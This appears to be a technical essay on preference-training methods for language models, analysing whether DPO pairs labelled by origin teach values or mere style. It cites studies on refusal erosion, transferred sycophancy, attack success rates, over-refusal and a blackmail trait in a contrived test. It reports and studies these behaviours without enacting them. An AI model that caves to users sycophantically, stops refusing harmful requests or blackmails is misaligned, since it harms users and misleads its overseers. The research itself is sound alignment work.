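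In some experiments, a weaker model's answers replaced some or all of the student's during training. On average, the weaker model's tokens got negative scores, so training moved the student away from that model. But when the teacher found one of those tokens more probable than the student did, training still raised that token's probability. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student had an average mathematics score of 35.7 before training, 48.3 after training on its own answers and 56.3 after training on only the weaker model's. A 4-billion-parameter student scored 62.2 after training on its own answers and 70.5 after training on only the weaker model's. When the students reasoned at length before answering, the gains over training on their own answers were only 1 to 2 points.

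In the three-answer example, such a teacher would also score the third answer. If that answer became too probable, its tokens would get negative scores as soon as they appeared in the training text, a check that a preference pair lacks.

### When good habits are among the rejected answers

An aligned model's habitual answer is often a good one, so rejecting it may make a worse answer more likely. Suppose the prompt in the three-answer example is a harmful request. The chosen answer is a teacher's refusal, the habitual answer is the model's own refusal, and the third answer complies. The model refuses 65 percent of the time before training and 50 percent after one paired step, even though both answers in the pair were refusals.

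With separate logits, three steps would raise the refusal rate to 75 percent as the teacher's refusal gained probability. Razin and colleagues found that a real model can instead become steadily less likely to refuse. But their pairs came from a single model, and a teacher's refusal may differ enough from the student's to gain probability normally. It is therefore uncertain how often displacement affects pairs labelled by origin, though it probably depends on how closely the teacher's answers resemble the student's.

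The damage also depends on which answer is next most likely. If the 0.35 consisted of another refusal at 0.30 and a compliant answer at 0.05, one paired step would raise compliance only to 0.07. A model with many ways of refusing is therefore better protected than one with a single stock phrase. Similarly, if a model usually admits that it doesn't know something, and its next most likely answer is a confident guess, rejecting the admission makes the guess more probable.

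Limiting the rejected term would slow such losses, and filtering out pairs of similar answers would prevent some of them. But filtering requires comparing the answers' content, at least through the model's embeddings, and labelling by origin was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary. Developers can't detect the problem from the training loss, which fell in the refusal experiments while the models became less safe. They would have to sample new answers during training and check how often the model still refuses or admits ignorance.

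## Does the model learn a value or a distance from its prior?

Counting refusals shows whether training has changed a model's behaviour, but not what the model has learned to prefer. A model that refuses more often may have come to favour harmless answers, or it may only have moved away from its old answers, some of which were harmful. When the rejected answers are the model's own samples, the reward that ideal DPO learns is the log density ratio

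$$r(x, y) = \log \pi_w(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

up to a constant for each prompt. The first term rewards an answer for being typical of the chosen source. The second rewards it for being something the model was unlikely to say.

### Making the two readings exact

Split an answer into its content, here whether it is honest, and everything else about it, $s$, which includes wording, length and the habits of its author. A model has learned to value honesty if

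$$r(x, \text{honest}, s) > r(x, \text{dishonest}, s)$$

for nearly every topic $x$ and every style $s$. A stronger version requires the honest answer to get the higher reward even when the dishonest one is in the style that training favoured. A model can pass the weaker test and fail the stronger one.

On the other reading, the model has learned a preference for whatever it would not have said. In its pure form, the reward depends only on the prior distribution:

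$$r(x, y) = -k\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-k}$$

At k = 0.5, each answer's new probability is proportional to the square root of its old one, so common answers become less common and rare ones less rare. At k = 1, every answer is equally probable, including gibberish. Above 1, the answers that used to be least probable become the most probable. Models that still write well don't behave like this, so distance from the prior can't be all they learned, but it might still explain how they choose among fluent answers.

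The two readings are hard to tell apart in a badly behaved model. Suppose a model gives one honest answer with probability 0.10 and one dishonest answer with probability 0.90. A distance reward with k = 0.5 raises its honesty from 10 to 25 percent, which an observer could easily mistake for learning to value honesty. But if the model starts out honest 90 percent of the time, the same reward lowers its honesty to 75 percent. An aligned model is therefore a better test, because its good answers are mostly the ones it was already likely to give.

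### A change of dialect and a change of honesty

A chosen source could share the model's values and differ from it only in dialect. For example, both might be honest in 90 percent of their answers, while the model uses American spelling in 98 percent of its answers and the source uses British spelling in 98 percent. If a script always marks the source's answer as chosen, the average DPO loss starts at 0.69 and can fall to about 0.03, because spelling alone identifies the chosen answer in nearly every pair. The ideal reward for British over American spelling is 7.8. The reward for honesty is zero, so the model is still honest in 90 percent of its answers after training, whatever the value of β.

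Another source might write exactly as the model does but give honest answers 98 percent of the time, while the model does so 50 percent of the time. The script labels these pairs the same way. The loss can now fall only to about 0.40, because in half the pairs both answers are honest or both are dishonest. The reward for honesty is 3.9, and every other feature gets zero. Such pairs can't teach honesty any better than this, but a developer who judged by the loss would think the dialect experiment had gone much better.

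The difference in loss comes from the numbers, not from what the model learned. If the second model had been honest in only 2 percent of its answers, the two losses would have had the same minimum. The second experiment also shows that labeling answers by their origin can teach a value well, though any other differences between the two authors cause problems.

A third dialect would help to interpret the first experiment. The test would offer the trained model a choice between its old American answer and the same answer in Scots. Neither the model nor the British source ever wrote Scots, so the training data don't settle which answer the model should prefer. We would expect it to prefer Scots if it had learned to move away from its prior, but would have no particular reason to expect this if it had learned to imitate the British source.

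For the same reason, the honesty experiment doesn't guarantee that the model learned a value in the full sense. If every prompt was about medicine, the model may have learned to be honest only about medicine.

### The sceptical argument

The case against learning a value from pairs labelled by origin runs as follows:

1. The DPO loss can recover only the density ratio between chosen and rejected answers.
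2. When the label records the author, this ratio contains every difference between the two authors.
3. Training relies on the feature that separates the authors most easily, which is usually a matter of style.
4. The model therefore learns the value weakly or not at all.

The claim about the density ratio follows from the theorem of Pan and colleagues, at least for ideal training on independently drawn answers. But it doesn't rule out that the model learns a value. A human judge's labels also determine a reward only for answers like those in the data, and nobody concludes from this that human feedback can't teach a value. How a network treats new prompts depends on the concepts it used to fit the old ones. Honesty appears in a vast number of the texts used for pre-training, and the model may well use that concept if it helps to predict the label.

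The ratio contains every difference between the authors, and values may be among those differences. The best evidence for this comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They studied a form of sycophancy in which a model answers a factual question correctly and then gives up its answer when the user objects. They tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to an order to admit the mistake.

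The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model gave in to the user 12 percent of the time after SFT and 32 percent after DPO. About half of its DPO pairs are labelled by origin, with Qwen3 32B's answer always chosen over Qwen3 0.6B's. The larger Qwen model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller. After training on these pairs alone, the OLMo model gave in 35 percent of the time. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, so that the smaller model's answer was always chosen, the rate fell to 0.6 percent.

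Almost none of the pairs show the behaviour. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 involve a user correcting a fact, and in those the user is asking for an update that the model missed. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6 percent of the time, so one would expect training on this data to reduce sycophancy. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a leading attribution method ranked as most responsible made no difference.

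Blank and colleagues then trained 15 students on pairs from different combinations of nine teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the students' rates. The density ratio therefore affects a disposition that the training answers hardly ever display. SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the contrast with the rejected answers also matters.

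Larger models in these families are generally both more capable and more sycophantic, so the students may have learned to resemble a large model, including its sycophancy. Even so, labels that record only which model wrote each answer would have carried a disposition across topics, which is enough to refute "not at all". This offers developers little reassurance, though, because nobody chose that disposition. The rejected answers also came from a separate model, not the student. If the result carries over to self-generated rejections, the effect should depend on how the teacher's rate of sycophancy compares with the student's own.

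### Does training take the easiest feature?

The claim about easy features has support from theory. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse DPO for models whose reward is a weighted sum of features. Take the simplest case, where the two answers in every pair differ in one content feature and one style feature. Let $m_c$ be the share of pairs in which content favours the chosen answer minus the share in which it favours the rejected one, and let $m_s$ be the same quantity for style. Let $\rho$ be the share of pairs in which content and style favour the same answer minus the share in which they disagree. As long as margins are small, the weight on style settles at

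$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{m_s - \rho\, m_c}{1 - \rho^2}$$

and the weight on content follows the same formula with $m_c$ and $m_s$ swapped. The size of the dataset doesn't appear, so collecting more pairs of the same kind won't reduce the model's reliance on style.

If a script labels the pairs by author, content might favour the chosen answer in 55 percent of pairs and style in 60 percent, independently of each other. Then $m_c$ is 0.10, $m_s$ is 0.20 and $\rho$ is 0.02. Style gets about twice the weight of content. The formula gives weight to every feature that helps to predict the label, not only the easiest one.

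Moya and colleagues prove that the weight on style is generally not zero when style correlates with either the label or the content. But the weight can be zero if the judge ignores style, even when style correlates strongly with content. Suppose such a judge picks the answer with better content 60 percent of the time, and style agrees with content in 80 percent of pairs. Style then favours the chosen answer in 56 percent of pairs, so $m_s$ is 0.12. This equals $\rho\, m_c$, or 0.6 × 0.2, so the weight on style is zero. Nothing produces this cancellation when answers are labelled by origin, because style then predicts the author even between answers with the same content.

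Experiments with real networks give less clear-cut results. Moya and colleagues trained a language model (Llama 3.2 1B, according to *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post on the same work) to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but in the training data irrelevant facts such as lobby size were correlated with quality. After ordinary DPO, the model picked the better hotel 92 percent of the time on similar data, 74 percent when the irrelevant facts were no longer correlated with quality, and 64 percent when they pointed to the worse hotel. That last figure is still above chance, so the relevant facts had more influence than the irrelevant ones. In a small neural network trained on artificial features, the irrelevant features had more influence, and accuracy fell to about 25 percent when their correlation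 with quality was reversed.

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about values. They showed a model up to 40 choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always prefer an option that combined avoiding harm with formal language over one that combined justice with informal language. They then swapped the pairings and asked the model which option the user would choose. On average, nine widely used models chose the option with the user's preferred value only 30 percent of the time, and all nine were below 50 percent. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and telling the models to go by the value helped only a little.

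The examples fit both explanations equally well, so neither answer is a mistake. The result shows which explanation the models tend to choose when the evidence doesn't decide, so it is weaker evidence against values than it seems. The models also inferred a stranger's preferences from a prompt, without any training, so we can learn little from the benchmark about what DPO would do to their own preferences.

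Varied prompts give another reason to think the model learns a value rather than a distance from its prior. A style feature works as a shortcut only if it distinguishes the teacher's responses from the student's across the whole dataset. If the teacher uses headings more often than the student in recipes but less often in letters, headings may not predict the author overall, while a difference in honesty across all topics would still predict it. However, a network can learn one style rule for recipes and another for letters, and some habits, such as a favourite opening phrase, appear in an author's responses on every topic.

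Refusals are a particularly bad case. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that half of Llama 3 8B's replies to harmful requests open with "I cannot provide information". If a developer trains this model to prefer a teacher's refusals to its own, that phrase alone identifies the rejected answer in about half of the pairs, unless the teacher also uses it. The model can lower its loss by dropping the phrase without learning anything about harm.

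### When outside answers made models less safe than their own

The most direct experiment on the sceptical argument concerns safety. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model went through SFT on 100,000 examples, half of them about safety, and then three epochs of DPO at β = 0.1. Every DPO run used the same 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and only the response pairs differed.

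Three of the recipes label pairs by origin. They reject the model's own answer and prefer, depending on the recipe, the answer people chose in the original dataset, one by GPT-4o, or one by a larger open model. Two recipes pool answers from several models and use a reward model to pick the best and the worst. The "peer" pool holds answers from the six models in the experiment, and the full pool adds answers from GPT-4o and four larger models. Another recipe uses the dataset's original human-judged pairs. The last uses a reward model to rank several of the model's own answers.

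To measure safety, Wang and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful requests, such as one for a script that exploits security holes. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the percentage of replies that got a 5, the most harmful rating.

| Chosen and rejected answers | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
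| Human-preferred over own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o's over own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 53.8 |
| Larger model's over own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 54.8 |
| Peer pool, judged | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28.3 |
| Full pool, judged | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22.2 |
| Original pairs, judged by people | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 25.7 |
| Own answers, judged | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14.3 |

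For every model, all three recipes that labeled answers by origin did worse than all four that used judged pairs. Training on the model's own judged answers gave the lowest or joint-lowest rate in every column. The pattern was similar with 10,000 prompts from a different safety dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models trained on outside answers learned superficial cues instead of safety. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, but it fell slowly when the model's own judged answers were used. A linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, but it often confused the chosen and rejected answers when the model had written both. Across all models and training recipes, attack success was lowest when the classifier did moderately well. Pairs it could hardly separate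 presumably carried too weak a signal about safety.

The collapse of the loss and the easy separation are expected if the models learned style, but the two thought experiments show that neither proves it. A falling loss means that the model has learned some difference between the authors, which could include a difference in values. When the loss falls this fast, the weight in the DPO gradient also drops to near zero, so the models may have learned little about safety because training had almost stopped.

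The attempts to find the superficial cue failed. Llama 2's attack success rate was 51 percent when the chosen answers were the human-preferred ones. Matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers changed it to 49 percent. Removing stray formatting, such as markers for the user's turn, raised it to 60 percent. Keeping only pairs with answers equally relevant to the prompt resulted in 53 percent. With 100 requests, chance can easily move these rates by five points.

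A sceptic can fairly answer that if several style cues each identify the author, removing one hardly makes the authors harder to tell apart. But nobody has yet shown which cue the models used, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

### What else changed between the recipes

For the pairs in the top rows of the table, an outside author wrote the chosen answer and a script assigned the label, while for those in the bottom row, the model wrote both answers and a reward model assigned the label. Either the change in who wrote the answers or the change in how they were labeled could explain the improvement.

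The rows in between suggest that the labels matter more. Averaged over the six models, the attack success rate was 55 percent for the three recipes that labeled answers by origin and 25 percent for the two judged pools, even though most answers in those pools came from other models. With the model's own judged answers, the rate was 14 percent, so the pools achieved nearly three quarters of that reduction. The dataset's original pairs, which were judged by people and came entirely from outside models, did as well as the pools.

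Wang and colleagues describe a variant that would separate the two factors by having a reward model choose between the outside answer and the model's own. Their tables include no results for this variant or for the models before DPO. Without the pre-DPO results, it isn't clear whether labeling answers by origin made the models less safe or only failed to make them safer.

The attack success rate is also an imperfect measure, because a model that refuses every request or answers in gibberish would score a perfect zero. The ranking depends on the measure used. On a cruder one, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, models trained on the full pool did best, averaging 36 percent, compared with 54 percent for models trained on their own judged answers. These last models often avoided harm without using a standard refusal, which may well be better behaviour.

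The answer also depends on the value. In separate runs on general prompts, Wang and colleagues tested the same recipes on TruthfulQA. In all six cases, models trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers to their own scored 4 to 11 points higher than models trained on their own judged answers. This recipe therefore looks good for truthfulness, even though it looks nearly the worst for harmlessness. This is probably because GPT-4o's answers repeat fewer falsehoods, and the models imitated that along with everything else.

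No study has repeated the experiment with one factor held fixed, but two come close. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, human-written refusals caused problems that the model's own refusals did not. Outside DPO, *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares three ways to teach safety without losing reasoning ability. Data from an outside teacher gave the worst trade-off, the model's own demonstrations gave a better one, and feedback on each token of its own fresh answers gave the best. Both results suggest that authorship matters in its own right, but neither shows how much of the gap in attack success authorship explains.

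The confound also appears in data built specifically to teach values. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes 5,386 preference pairs, and an expert wrote the accepted answer in 91 percent of them. If models wrote all the rejected answers, a classifier could label about 95 percent of the pairs correctly by choosing the human-written answer where there was one and guessing on the rest. The experts' answers may be much better, but a model can fit the labels without learning why.

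### When values change during post-training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' values through training in *Value Drifts*. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration, at many points during SFT and preference training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

SFT set the models' stances early in training. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 points, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. About 72 percent of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral. Models trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset in which 67 percent of such answers were supportive, became more supportive. The models learned these stances from the demonstrations,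 although neither dataset was meant to teach a stance.

Preference training on two popular datasets changed stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the shift minimal, which slightly understates it. DPO moved most stances by about 10 points, but SimPO, a variant without a reference policy, raised support on climate change by 27 points. The researchers attribute the generally small effects to the preference pairs, in which the chosen and rejected answers mostly took similar stances but differed in verbosity, tone or style.

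To test this explanation, they ran an experiment similar to the thought experiment about honesty. Qwen2.5 72B wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. Because the same model wrote both, style could give little indication of which answer was chosen. DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points when the supporting answers were chosen. When the opposing answers were chosen, the trained model moved toward opposition but didn't adopt it as its main stance.

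Bhatia and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the pull of the reference policy. Log-odds offer a simple way to see it. A push that takes a stance from 50 to 95 percent takes one that starts at 5 percent only to 50. Pairs with a clear contrast in values can therefore shift a model's stance, but the same pairs move different models by very different amounts. (Bhatia and colleagues also report that a larger β allowed larger shifts. In the ideal solution it's the other way round, and the likeliest reason for the discrepancy is that short training runs stop far from that solution.)

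A stance on immigration is much narrower than honesty, and these models were small, but Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar pattern in far larger ones. The team applied only SFT to the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models scored much like the production models on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, needless refusals and cheating at a programming task. The finding surprised the team, who warn that it may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

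A follow-up post, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that removing the training examples that show an unwanted trait often doesn't remove the trait from the model. The traits include negative emotion, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test. As with sycophancy in OLMo, it seems that a model can learn a trait from examples that look harmless.

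These findings weaken the sceptical argument. On the first training step, rejecting a model's own samples is equivalent to SFT on the chosen answers, and SFT seems to shape a model's values more than any other training stage. If so, a model can learn values, good or bad, quite well by imitation when the source of the chosen answers shows them consistently. The main doubt is whether this works on an aligned model. Bhatia's models and the Gemini models had no earlier post-training to overwrite, whereas an aligned model already has dispositions, and its good answers are among the rejected ones.

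### Tests that would separate the readings

The readings make different predictions about pairs the model has never seen, if the two answers in each pair differ in only one way. The table shows what an aligned, mostly honest model should prefer under each reading after training with its own answers as the rejected examples.

| Held-out pair | If it learned honesty | If it imitates the source | If it learned distance from its prior |
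|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest answers in the same style | Honest | Honest, if the source was more honest than the model | Dishonest, since it seldom lied before |
| Same content in its old style and in the source's | Neither | The source's style | The source's style |
| Same content in its old style and in a third author's | Neither | No clear preference | The third author's style |
| Its old honest answer and a dishonest one in the source's style | Honest | Depends on how much the sources differ in each | Dishonest |

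A researcher can infer a model's preferences from its implicit rewards. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) measure how much a model relies on style. They change an answer's style while keeping its substance, compute the implicit reward margin $m$ between the two versions, and average $m^2$ over many such pairs. The average is zero if restyling never changes the reward.

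The measure needs a counterpart for values, which would be the margin between an honest and a dishonest answer written in the same style. This margin should be measured in the model's old style, the source's style and a third style. A large and steady margin across all three would be good evidence that the model learned a value. A margin that appears only in the source's style would suggest imitation. If an editing model does the restyling, it should rewrite both answers so that its own habits don't become a new way to tell them apart.

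However, implicit rewards measure only what training changed. A model that was already honest may give honest answers no extra reward and still write them. Researchers should therefore also compare answers sampled before and after training. *DCRM* (2025) suggests a convenient method. A language model lists the three most prominent differences between the chosen and rejected answers, then does the same for answers from the trained and untrained models. If the first list includes honesty and headings but the second includes only headings, the model has learned the formatting rather than the honesty it was meant to learn.

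Success on new prompts of the same kind doesn't show that a model has learned a value. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed, fluent sentence unrelated to the request. Within about 100 steps, the model produced either text almost perfectly, both on harmful requests it had trained on and on new ones. It had learned to attach a string to a category of request. A good test of harmlessness therefore includes requests where the stock phrase doesn't help, such as a long task that turns harmful halfway through.

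Other tests change the training data. One trains the student on pairs about medicine and tests its honesty about history. Another compares two sets of chosen responses that have the same style but opposite values. A single model can write both sets, honestly under one instruction and flatteringly under another. If both sets change the student in the same way, it has learned only to move away from its original answers.

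The dispute over *More is Less* could best be settled by an experiment that uses existing methods. A judge would compare the answers in each pair where GPT-4o's was chosen over the model's own, and the model would be trained only on pairs where GPT-4o's was clearly safer. Which model wrote an answer would still perfectly predict its label, but the labels would now be correct. If the average attack success rate stayed near 55 percent, the likely cause would be how easily the two models' answers can be told apart. If it fell to the level of the judged pools, the main cause of the original result would be incorrect labels.

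## Building pairs so that the rejection carries a value

Even if every label were corrected, a classifier could pick out GPT-4o's answers by their style. Developers can make style less of a clue by building pairs whose answers differ in little except the value they want to teach. Most of the methods below still take the rejected answer from the model being trained or a copy of it, and differ mainly in where the better answer comes from.

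### Judging the model's own answers

In the simplest recipe, a judge picks the best and worst of the model's own answers. The model wrote both, so authorship can't predict which one is rejected. Wang and colleagues trained their safest models on such pairs.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model grade its own answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and graded each one three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a pair, unless they tied, and DPO on these pairs produced the next model. Two rounds of DPO raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.9 to 20.4 percent. Adding only the good answers to the training data didn't help, so the rejected ones seem to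 have mattered.

The answers also grew to 2.3 times their original length. Part of the fourth point in the grading prompt went to answers "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", so style counted toward the grade by design. A model trained on the resulting pairs also learns whatever the judge favours besides quality. The judge's agreement with people depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Before any DPO, a model fine-tuned only on the human-written answers agreed with people on about 65 percent of pairs with this prompt, but only 27 percent with another published one.

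Small models are poor judges of their own answers. In *Just Say What You Want* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Mistral 7B graded its own answers to about 60,000 prompts and gave some 80 percent of them four out of five. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) includes an example where two answers are equally bad. A user who has been asking how to ruin someone's reputation wants to call a person an offensive name. One answer from LLaMA-7B suggests doing it in a tweet, and the other suggests a more general insult. As judge, LLaMA-7B gave the second a 58 percent chance of being better, a wider margin than it gave most pairs. Training on this pair can't make a model more harmless, since both answers help with the insult.

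### Editing an answer instead of replacing it

A second recipe is to revise the model's answer slightly and use the original as the rejected example. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) sampled one answer per prompt from Llama 3 8B and asked GPT-4 Turbo to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging with minimal changes.

In one of their pairs, the user supplies a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to it. Llama's answer gives the number in Paris as two in one line and three in the next. The revision keeps the outline and corrects the first count to three, but also adds a closing sentence and a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". Training on the pair therefore teaches the model to embellish as well as to be accurate.

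The running example shows why a clean edit would be useful. The model is honest in half of its answers and uses style A in 10 percent. Suppose an editor makes only the flattering answers honest and leaves their style unchanged. All of the chosen answers and none of the rejected ones are then honest, so the first training step pushes honesty with a strength of 1.00. Style A appears in 10 percent of both, so its push is zero. When a script preferred an outside author's answers, the strengths were 0.30 for honesty and 0.80 for style A.

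D'Oosterlinck and colleagues included a control that isolates the effect of editing. On the same 32,000 prompts, they paired Llama's answer with a new one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote without seeing Llama's. The rejected answers were the same as in the dataset of revisions, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers in both. The revisions shared 43 percent of their distinct tokens with the originals, compared with 24 percent for the new answers. A third dataset contained pairs of Llama's own answers that GPT-4 Turbo had judged.

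They tested the models on two sets of questions from MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored about 41 percent on each set before training. The table gives the change in score, in points, averaged over 18 checkpoints of each training run. APO-zero is a loss the same team designed.

| Chosen answer | DPO, first set | DPO, second set | APO-zero, first set | APO-zero, second set |
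|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's own, picked by the judge | +0.56 | +2.71 | +0.02 | +2.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision | −1.68 | +2.77 | +2.93 | +4.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answer | −6.94 | −4.40 | −2.72 | −12.02 |

With DPO, training on revisions gave scores 5 to 7 points higher than training on fresh answers by the same author. SFT on the fresh answers raised scores by 0.49 and 2.73 points, so the damage came from contrasting them with Llama's answers. This is stronger evidence than most for the sceptical argument about labels by origin, but it comes from one small model, and the scores measure knowledge and reasoning, not values.

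Revisions beat the judged pairs clearly only with APO-zero, whose loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_l)\big)$$

DPO's loss can fall even while the implicit rewards of both answers drop, and this is a particular danger when the answers are as similar as these. APO-zero's loss has a separate term for the chosen answer, which gets worse if that answer's reward drops. On the first step, the two losses move the model in the same direction. Suppose the rejected answer's reward later reaches −3 while the chosen answer's is still zero. DPO then gives both answers a weight of about 0.05. APO-zero gives the rejected answer about the same weight but gives the chosen one 0.25, so training keeps raising the chosen answer's reward after it has mostly stopped lowering the rejected one's.

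The main result of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues is a gain of 7.65 points, from the best of 18 checkpoints on the first set of questions. The average gain of 2.93 is a fairer guide. DPO on the editor's revisions also lengthened the model's answers by 966 characters, compared with 341 for the judged pairs. The editor, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote every word that appears only in a chosen answer, so a model can still learn the editor's style. Asking the editor to change one property, such as a false claim, would leave less room for this than asking for clarity, correctness and engagement together.

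### One model under two instructions

A developer can build pairs without an outside author by giving one model two instructions. Yang and colleagues had an unaligned LLaMA model continue each conversation twice, once with a short description such as "harmless" in parentheses before its reply and once with "harmful". The reply to the "harmless" prompt automatically became the chosen one.

For the user who wants to insult someone, the chosen reply calls it a bad idea and warns of serious consequences for the other person. The rejected reply begins, "By all means, please do". No judge compared the two, so this is still a label by origin, determined only by the instruction. But the same model wrote both replies, and they differ because of the instructions and chance.

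Yang and colleagues say the instructions should produce answers that differ on the intended property, but should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible. Similar wording helps prevent unintended differences between the answers. If the chosen instruction were a long paragraph about ethics and the rejected one a single word, the answers might also differ in length or formality, and those differences would predict the label. In practice, the team found that matching the wording was often more worthwhile than maximizing the contrast.

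They trained a preference model on the pairs and then used reinforcement learning, so their results are better evidence about the pairs than about DPO. People rated the resulting models side by side, with the two ratings in each comparison adding up to 9. When a 7-billion-parameter model produced the data, matched instructions scored 5.62 on harmlessness and judged pairs scored 3.38. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 4.71 and 4.29. Matched instructions therefore seem most useful when the judge is weak.

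With the smaller model, SFT on the chosen answers alone scored 4.49 for harmlessness, about the same as the 4.51 from training on pairs. On prompts asking for help or advice, the pairs did much better, at 5.73 compared with 3.27. These figures suggest that adding the rejected answers made the model much more helpful than imitation alone did, but hardly any more harmless.

Xu and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for one answer worth 10 out of 10 and another worth 3, then raised the lower number in later rounds to make the two answers in each pair harder to tell apart. The model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 21.5 percent before the first round to 25.9 percent after the third. With the lower number fixed at 3, it reached only 23.7 percent. Some of the chosen answers opened with phrases like "Okay, here is a 10-score answer", which would have revealed the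 label. The team searched for such phrases and removed the answers that contained them, but a text search can find only the traces that someone has thought to look for.

*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that a model may also misunderstand an instruction, or that the answer meant to be worse may turn out better by chance. Its method therefore has the model score both answers afterwards, again using a pair of contrasting prompts.

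### Who writes the refusal

In the safety pairs that Li and colleagues built, human-written refusals caused over-refusal and forgetting, while refusals that the model wrote under a system prompt did not. They attribute the difference to the low probability that the model gives the human text. Training pushes harder on less likely tokens, because the push on a token's logit is one minus the token's probability. If the model gives each token of its own refusal a probability of 0.8 and each token of a human refusal 0.2, the push from the human text is four times as strong. Training also has to change how the model writes before the model can produce the human text.

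The content of the refusals suggests another reason. The person's stock apology would fit a request for a soup recipe as well as one for a computer virus, so a model can learn to give it in response to any request. Most of the model's own refusal, which recommends antivirus software, makes sense only as a response to the virus request. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and a person could write specific refusals too.

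Their successful scheme contrasts an instructed answer with an ordinary one, so any habit the system prompt induces, such as a more formal tone, also predicts the label. Generating the two answers from opposed instructions of the same form would cancel some of these habits. If the model already refuses without the system prompt, the pair contains two refusals and is a false negative.

Maiya and colleagues also contrast instructed with uninstructed answers, but their teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, writes the instructed ones. The answers in each pair therefore differ both in whether the model was given the constitution and in which model wrote them, so the student could learn either difference.

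Some results go beyond imitation of a surface style. To measure which traits a model prefers, the team offered it two at a time from a list of about 150, let it adopt one without naming it, and had GLM 4.5 Air identify the choice. Training made the models more likely to adopt traits like those in the constitution and less likely to adopt opposite traits that the constitution didn't mention. After training for the "loving" persona, the average correlation between the three students' trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87. The shared constitution could explain this convergence, but so could the shared teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, which also judged the choices.

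In a test of persistence, the original model answered a question, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. A classifier's F1 score for recognising the persona, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was between 0.66 and 0.84 after DPO alone. It rose to between 0.86 and 0.95 after further SFT on 12,000 texts the student had written, in which it described itself or talked to itself in character. Much of the persona's robustness therefore came from a stage with no teacher and no rejected answers.

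One persona, "flourishing", is a candid assistant that tells hard truths. After training on this persona, the TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 for the Qwen student and from 45.9 to 42.9 for Llama, and barely changed for Gemma. If training had taught candour as a general value, the scores might have risen. Avoiding common falsehoods takes knowledge as well as candour, so these results are only weak evidence against a learned value, but they don't support one either. A more direct test would have each student write its own chosen answers under the constitution.

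### A copy trained to misbehave

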